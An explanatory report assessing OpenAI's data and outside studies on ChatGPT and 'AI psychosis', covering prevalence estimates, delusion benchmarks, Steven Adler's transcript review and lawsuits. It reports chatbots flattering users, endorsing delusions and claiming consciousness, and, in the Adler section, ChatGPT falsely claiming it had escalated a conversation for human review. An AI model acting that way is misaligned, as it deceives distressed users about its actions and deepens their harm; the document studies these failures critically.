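The clinicians' comparison is the most persuasive of the three because it relies on human judgement, and it shows the smallest improvement. If GPT-5 first cut GPT-4o's bad replies by 25% and the October update then cut the rest by 65%, about 26% would remain (0.75 × 0.35). The clinicians' result implies that 61% remained. These figures come from different sets of conversations, so they need not match, but the gap is a reason not to apply the 65% figure to hard cases.

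OpenAI gave only the relative change, so a 39% fall could be a drop from 50% of replies to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. It also did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. The 677 appears to be the total number of replies rated, since the corresponding numbers for all three areas add up to 1,814 and OpenAI says that experts reviewed "more than 1,800 model responses". Each model may therefore have contributed only a few hundred.

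Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. With only two answers to choose from, they could often have agreed by chance. Two people who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). OpenAI described the agreement as fair and acknowledged the disagreements. Where psychiatrists disagree about the right reply, a 92% compliance rate mostly measures how often the model follows the standard OpenAI chose.

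Some of the improvement was also lost within six weeks. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI released on 12 November, scored 88% on the mental health test, against 94% for October GPT-5 in the same run. OpenAI called this a slight regression, but the failure rate doubled, from about 6% to 12%. Early measurements on live users suggested a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence. August GPT-5 scored 51% for emotional reliance in OpenAI's October report and 69% in its November report, so either the test or the grading must have changed, which is a reason to be wary of small differences between the reports.

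### What 0.07% means

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number at 560,000 people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one category, so the percentages can't be added.

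The estimate depends on software that looks for rare signs in an enormous number of conversations. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. To catch a useful share of real cases, it accepts some false alarms. A novelist's draft or a relative's description of someone else's breakdown could plausibly cause one. The share of users flagged is

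flagged share = (true rate × share of cases detected) + (share of users without symptoms × false-alarm rate)

The two invented scenarios below both produce OpenAI's figure.

| Among 1,000,000 weekly users | Many false alarms | Many missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Users with real symptoms | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of them detected | 80% | 60% |
| Real cases flagged | 400 | 600 |
| False-alarm rate among everyone else | 0.03% | 0.01% |
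| Users flagged by mistake | about 300 | about 100 |
| Total flagged | about 700 (0.07%) | about 700 (0.07%) |
| True rate | 0.05% | 0.10% |

In the first scenario, more than four in ten flags are wrong, even though the software wrongly flags only three in every 10,000 users without symptoms. In the second, the true rate is higher than the reported one because the software misses 400 people. Among 800 million users, 400,000 would have symptoms in the first scenario and 800,000 in the second. OpenAI has not published its detection or false-alarm rate, or said whether it corrected the 0.07% for errors, so outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth. The company warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods improved.

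It is also unclear how many delusional spirals the figure includes. OpenAI's taxonomy lists "isolated delusions" as a less severe sign, but the 0.07% refers to emergencies. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the figure can't be used to distinguish psychosis from delusions associated with AI. OpenAI might not have counted someone like James, who believed ChatGPT was sentient and calmly planned to move it onto a home computer.

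### What the estimate leaves out

The 0.07% figure is based on what users write, whatever the cause. A man whose psychosis began years before he opened ChatGPT counts the same as one whose delusion grew out of a conversation with it. Some of the users counted may have received good advice from ChatGPT. The estimate therefore can't show either how many people ChatGPT has harmed or that the chatbot merely reflects illness that was already there.

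OpenAI is better placed than anyone to separate these possibilities. Mehta and colleagues thought a deliberate experiment would be unethical, but A/B tests already assign users to different models for commercial reasons. If new signs of psychosis appeared less often among people assigned to GPT-5 than among those assigned to GPT-4o, that would be good evidence that the model makes a difference. The groups would have to be very large. Even with a million users in each, 700 flags in one group and 630 in the other would be barely distinguishable from chance. The October post contains no such comparison.

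OpenAI's weekly figure can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how long episodes last and how often they recur, which OpenAI did not report. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week and about 29 million if they were different people each week, but neither extreme is realistic.

OpenAI noted that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some of its hundreds of millions of users will inevitably show them. To judge whether 0.07% is high, readers would need to know what share of people of similar ages and in similar countries show comparable signs in an ordinary week. Medical records don't provide that figure because they count diagnoses, not signs in private writing.

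*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a hospital study, puts the prevalence of AI psychosis at 0.013% of patients who already had a psychosis diagnosis. OpenAI's figures are shares of all users or messages. The paper describes its figure as converging with OpenAI's, but the two measure different things and their similarity is a coincidence.

### Later tests and safeguards

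Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish new data within a year to show whether its changes had made these problems less common. OpenAI does not appear to have done so. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new estimate of how many showed signs of psychosis or mania. In August 2026, *An Echo Chamber of One* still used the October 2025 figures and described the scale of the problem as unclear.

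*About Chatbot Psychosis*, by Raicu, recounts that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The October post doesn't entirely fit that description, since its figure of 560,000 people a week was bound to make alarming headlines. But OpenAI published the 27% figure for August's GPT-5 only once it could put 92% beside it.

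Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did better than earlier models on the company's mental health tests. By August 2026 OpenAI was using a harder kind of test, in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the conversation can go in different directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores of 98.1% and 97.7% on mental health for the two new ChatGPT models.

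Those scores are shares of all the chatbot's messages in a conversation, while the earlier test graded only the last message, so they are not comparable with the 92%. A low failure rate per message can also leave many long conversations with at least one failure. If 1.9% of replies break the rules and the failures are independent, about 62% of 50-reply conversations will contain one or more. Real failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain any, but those that did would contain several. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't predict how often ordinary users would see failures.

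OpenAI has also tried to catch risks that build up over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

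A similar system might help with delusions, which can also develop over weeks and many separate chats, but OpenAI limited the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) likewise describes tests of this safeguard on conversations about self-harm and violence. The company named biology and cyber safety as areas where it might use the method next, and did not mention psychosis, mania or delusions.

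## How did the Human Line Project and other advocates judge these measures, and does the evidence support them?

Etienne Brisson, the Human Line Project's founder, has criticised OpenAI for keeping GPT-4o too long and has questioned the tests on which its newer models do well. Allan Brooks has sued the company. Neither man appears to have commented publicly on the April rollback or on the estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, has made the most pointed criticism of its reporting.

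### Was GPT-4o's retirement overdue?

Shortly before OpenAI removed GPT-4o in February 2026, Brisson called the removal overdue. The Human Line Project had by then compiled 300 cases, most involving GPT-4o, according to the Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. "There are a lot of people still in their delusion," he said. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the people suing OpenAI, said the company should have acted faster because it "had knowledge that their chatbot was killing people". OpenAI's spokeswoman called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company was still improving how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress.

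The 300 cases are weaker evidence against GPT-4o than they look, because the model's popularity alone would produce many of them. Suppose 70% of all long chatbot conversations in that period took place on GPT-4o. It would then account for about 210 of the 300 cases even if it were only as dangerous as the average model. To show that GPT-4o was unusually dangerous, the project would have to compare the model's share of cases with its share of use, which outsiders don't know.

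Spirals also happened on other companies' chatbots. Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, described two weeks of conversation with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a May 2026 BBC report republished by Hiru News. Grok told him that it was becoming conscious and that people were coming to kill him. He went outside with a hammer at three in the morning and found nobody there.

*DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, offers a fairer comparison because it tested every model on the same passages from real spirals. It counted how often each model's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's false belief. The rate was 50.3% for GPT-4o and 32.3% for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, but 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. The researchers advise against comparing companies, because the models came out at different times. Still,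 both rivals are newer than GPT-4o, so their makers had longer to learn from its failures. GPT-4o was apparently a step backwards for OpenAI, but not the worst model on the market.

OpenAI's own conduct is better evidence for the charge of delay. Altman said publicly in October 2025 that GPT-4o was harming some users, but the company kept offering it to subscribers for more than three months afterward. Edelson's allegation goes further. The strange emails that reached executives in March 2025 were about mystical revelations, not deaths. By the end of August, Matthew and Maria Raine had sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, but the lawsuit doesn't show that OpenAI knew their accusation was true.

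Users who campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o thought OpenAI was wrong to retire GPT-4o at all. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He called its removal "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, said her AI persona had made her more confident, and feared that losing GPT-4o could lead some users to suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Other users compared criticism of the model to the old panic about violent video games.

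This testimony has much the same weakness as the project's. It comes from people who came forward because they felt helped, as the project's comes from people who felt harmed, and nobody has counted both groups in a representative sample. Praise is also less reliable when it comes from people who are still in a spiral. James, who thought ChatGPT needed rescuing, would presumably have signed a petition to save it before he read about Brooks. This doesn't refute Estrella's account, because he says his life improved in ways other people could observe.

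The harm and the help may also have had the same source, GPT-4o's tendency to affirm people, which could comfort someone in despair and also encourage someone with a false theory. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who sits on the well-being council that OpenAI set up after the delusion cases emerged, said the model's sycophancy "kept a lot of people glued to it". Even if OpenAI had good reason to withdraw the model sooner, it could still have owed attached users a gentler transition than two weeks' notice.

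### Do people still spiral on newer models?

The BBC also asked Brisson about research in which GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude tended to lead users away from delusional thinking. He said such research is limited and that the project had also heard from people who spiralled while using these latest models. The BBC doesn't report how many. OpenAI told the BBC that its newer models "show strong performance in sensitive moments" and that independent researchers had validated this.

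Brisson and OpenAI could both be right, since a model can cause fewer spirals than its predecessor and still cause some. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT in which one of the researchers posed as Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man. By the end, Lee believed that reality was a computer simulation he could edit. The chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping him keep a log of the evidence.

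The researchers then gave five models this conversation as though it were their own. Each model received the full conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by one of 16 test prompts, and human raters scored the replies for risk and safety. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly, and generally got worse as the conversation grew longer. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 did well, and intervened more firmly when they had seen more of it. The safer models often took responsibility for earlier mistakes, so that Lee would not feel betrayed when they changed course.

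The researchers used the original GPT-4o of May 2024, so none of the 2025 updates can explain its poor result. The chatbot that became Anima was GPT-5 Instant, used in September 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI announced that GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better. Because a researcher deliberately steered that conversation, it can't be used to estimate how often this happened to real users, but it does show that the August version could be drawn into a full delusional system in a single conversation.

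*DelusionEval* (August 2026) is closer to real life because it uses chat logs from 18 people who had spiralled. Moore and colleagues found these people with help from Brisson, Brooks and the project, and cut their logs into 589 passages of up to 20 messages. The model under test replied to each of the user's messages, and another language model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed a given behaviour. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

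| Replies by | Delusional | Sycophantic | Relational (such as professing romantic feelings) | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% | under 1% |

The top row is a poor baseline because the researchers picked these passages for their bad replies, so almost any second attempt should look better. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, improved greatly. Comparing the lower two rows is fairer. Delusional replies fell by about 69% from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which supports OpenAI's claim of real progress. GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence or self-harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, up from 25.0% in the original conversations, but still did not do so in more than a third.

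The automated labels are also imperfect, matching human judgements 77.9% of the time in earlier checks. These mismatches matter less for the wide gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 than for small differences between newer models.

The two studies found different effects of long conversations. GPT-5.2 became safer as Nicholls and colleagues gave it more of Lee's story, but GPT-5.4 became more delusional as Moore and colleagues gave it more of a real user's message history. Each extra 100 messages raised its rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of bad behaviour in the earlier messages. In their most worrying example, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of history.

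One possible explanation is that Lee's story escalates steadily towards an unmistakable delusion, so reading more of it makes the danger clearer. Real logs wander between topics, and three hundred messages about a user's work, family and private theory may give a model more to agree with but no clearer sign of danger. If so, the result on real logs is the better guide to what happened to people like Brooks.

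Both studies sent text to the models through OpenAI's interface for software developers. Ordinary users see ChatGPT's website or app, where additional instructions and filters can change the replies. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere tested both routes for *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and similar themes. Many came from Spiral-Bench, an automated test on which GPT-5 had already scored as less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the summer of 2025. A language model played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the answers.

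On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn, and flattered users more often than it contradicted them. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning, whereas GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, which is a meaningful improvement for someone whose delusion is growing. These ratios are rough, though, because each model had 14 conversations on each route and agreement between the graders was only moderate.

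The same team found that GPT-5, accessed through the developer interface, showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in mid-August 2025. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI released its mental health update on 3 October, so this may be independent evidence that the update worked, but the researchers didn't establish the cause. GPT-5 also behaved somewhat worse on the website than through the developer interface.

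Brisson's complaint that such tests are limited is strongest on conversation length. The longest conversation that Nicholls and colleagues used, Lee's, has about 22,000 words, while Brooks's transcripts have over a million. John Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist, told CBS News that guardrails may "begin to fall apart" when a conversation reaches thousands of messages. Moore and colleagues found in their earlier study of chat logs that chatbots claimed sentience far more often in longer conversations.

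The tests also leave out memory. The Princeton team used temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't affect the next, and *DelusionEval* has no memory across conversations. Yet Micky Small and James both blamed ChatGPT's recall of old chats for part of what happened to them. If a user starts a new chat every morning, each chat might look short and harmless in a test, even though the delusion carries over from one to the next.

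Grading replies one at a time can also hide the problem. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole shows someone becoming psychotic. Helping a man format a letter to a government agency is innocuous unless it is his fortieth such letter in a fortnight.

*DelusionEval*'s results could be biased in either direction. After each test reply, the researchers return to the original transcript, so the user never reacts to what the new model wrote. The test therefore can't measure whether a model would have prevented weeks of delusion by challenging the user's theory on the first day, or whether a small lapse would have grown into a large one. Moore and colleagues think the test may underestimate the rate of harmful behaviour in some real settings, and caution that a good score doesn't show that a model is clinically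 safe.

The independent evidence supports OpenAI's claim about the direction of change, at least up to GPT-5.4, but doesn't rule out the cases Brisson describes. The project would need to publish how many of its new cases began on each model, with dates, to show whether such cases are rare or occur regularly.

### Steven Adler and the million words

With Brooks's permission, Adler read the transcripts of Brooks's entire spiral, which are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler's results on ChatGPT's flattery are the best-known part of the work. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) begins with what happened after the delusion ended.

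Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the matter for internal review. When he doubted this, it assured him that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that ChatGPT had manually triggered another. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

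None of this was true. ChatGPT cannot start a human review or detect whether OpenAI's software has flagged a conversation, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email. Brooks had just learned that ChatGPT had misled him for weeks, and when he complained, it produced more false statements. Adler mentions another distressed user, killed by police in April 2025, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

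Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that a "canned personalization response is not acceptable". The next reply was a general note that chatbots make mistakes, with a suggestion to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and again got no reply that addressed the details.

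Users in a spiral usually have no reason to press thumbs-down until the conversation is over, so a detailed complaint from someone who has recovered is unusually valuable. Adler accepts that OpenAI's support staff receive an enormous number of messages and that many aren't equipped to help people in crisis. He recommends that companies staff these teams properly, give chatbots an accurate list of their own features and regularly test whether the chatbots describe those features honestly.

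Adler's results with OpenAI's safety tools show that software existed that could detect the problem, but not whether OpenAI was running it on users' conversations in May 2025 or whether anyone would have looked at its output.

Adler distrusts what AI companies choose to publish about themselves, but Raicu notes that he has also called for them to disclose more. *The New York Times* published an opinion article by Adler the day after OpenAI released its October figures. Companies would have to publish such figures repeatedly to show whether matters are improving.

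The evidence supports him more on prevalence than on model behaviour. Outside researchers have tested OpenAI's claims about its models and broadly confirmed that the models had improved, but they can't check the 0.07% figure because only OpenAI can search its users' conversations. Nicholls and colleagues point to a study that found comparable rates of severe "reality distortion potential" in conversations with Claude. They warn that the definitions are broad and the detection methods differ, so the similarity only weakly supports OpenAI's number.

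GPT-5's behaviour reversed between August and October, which is another reason to test models repeatedly. The model name in the developer interface stayed the same, so anyone still relying on the August results in October would have been badly wrong. This change was an improvement, but an unannounced change for the worse would have been just as hard to notice.

### The lawsuits

Two American legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, announced Brooks's suit along with others in November 2025. The suits accuse ChatGPT of emotional manipulation, of "supercharging AI delusions" and of acting as a "suicide coach", allegations that the plaintiffs have to prove.

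Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, a California judge ruled that 13 suits against OpenAI should be consolidated, meaning the courts would handle them together. According to To Vima, the suits involve ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who killed another person. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable in any of them.

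The plaintiffs' lawyers say the lawsuits pushed OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, while OpenAI's public explanation was that few people still used the model. The judge's ruling can't have prompted the decision, because OpenAI had already announced the retirement. The lawsuits had been pending for months and may well have influenced the decision, but no public evidence shows how much.

A lawsuit can give a court much of the evidence researchers lack, because each side can demand documents from the other. The parties could compare a plaintiff's medical history with the complete transcripts and OpenAI's internal messages about the model's risks, which could test Edelson's claim about what the company knew. These records would not show how common spirals are, since people who sue are even less representative than people who join a support group. If the parties settle, the public may never see the documents.

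Moore and colleagues count five congressional hearings in 2025 on chatbots and mental health, and 42 American states have already demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs".

People were still filing new suits in September 2026. Prada (2026), in *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*, reports that a California man is suing OpenAI over a manic episode that ended in a suicide attempt. He alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions during the episode. This is easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT made a healthy man ill, because the chat logs should show what ChatGPT wrote to him. He would still have to persuade a court that he would have been harmed less if ChatGPT had answered differently.
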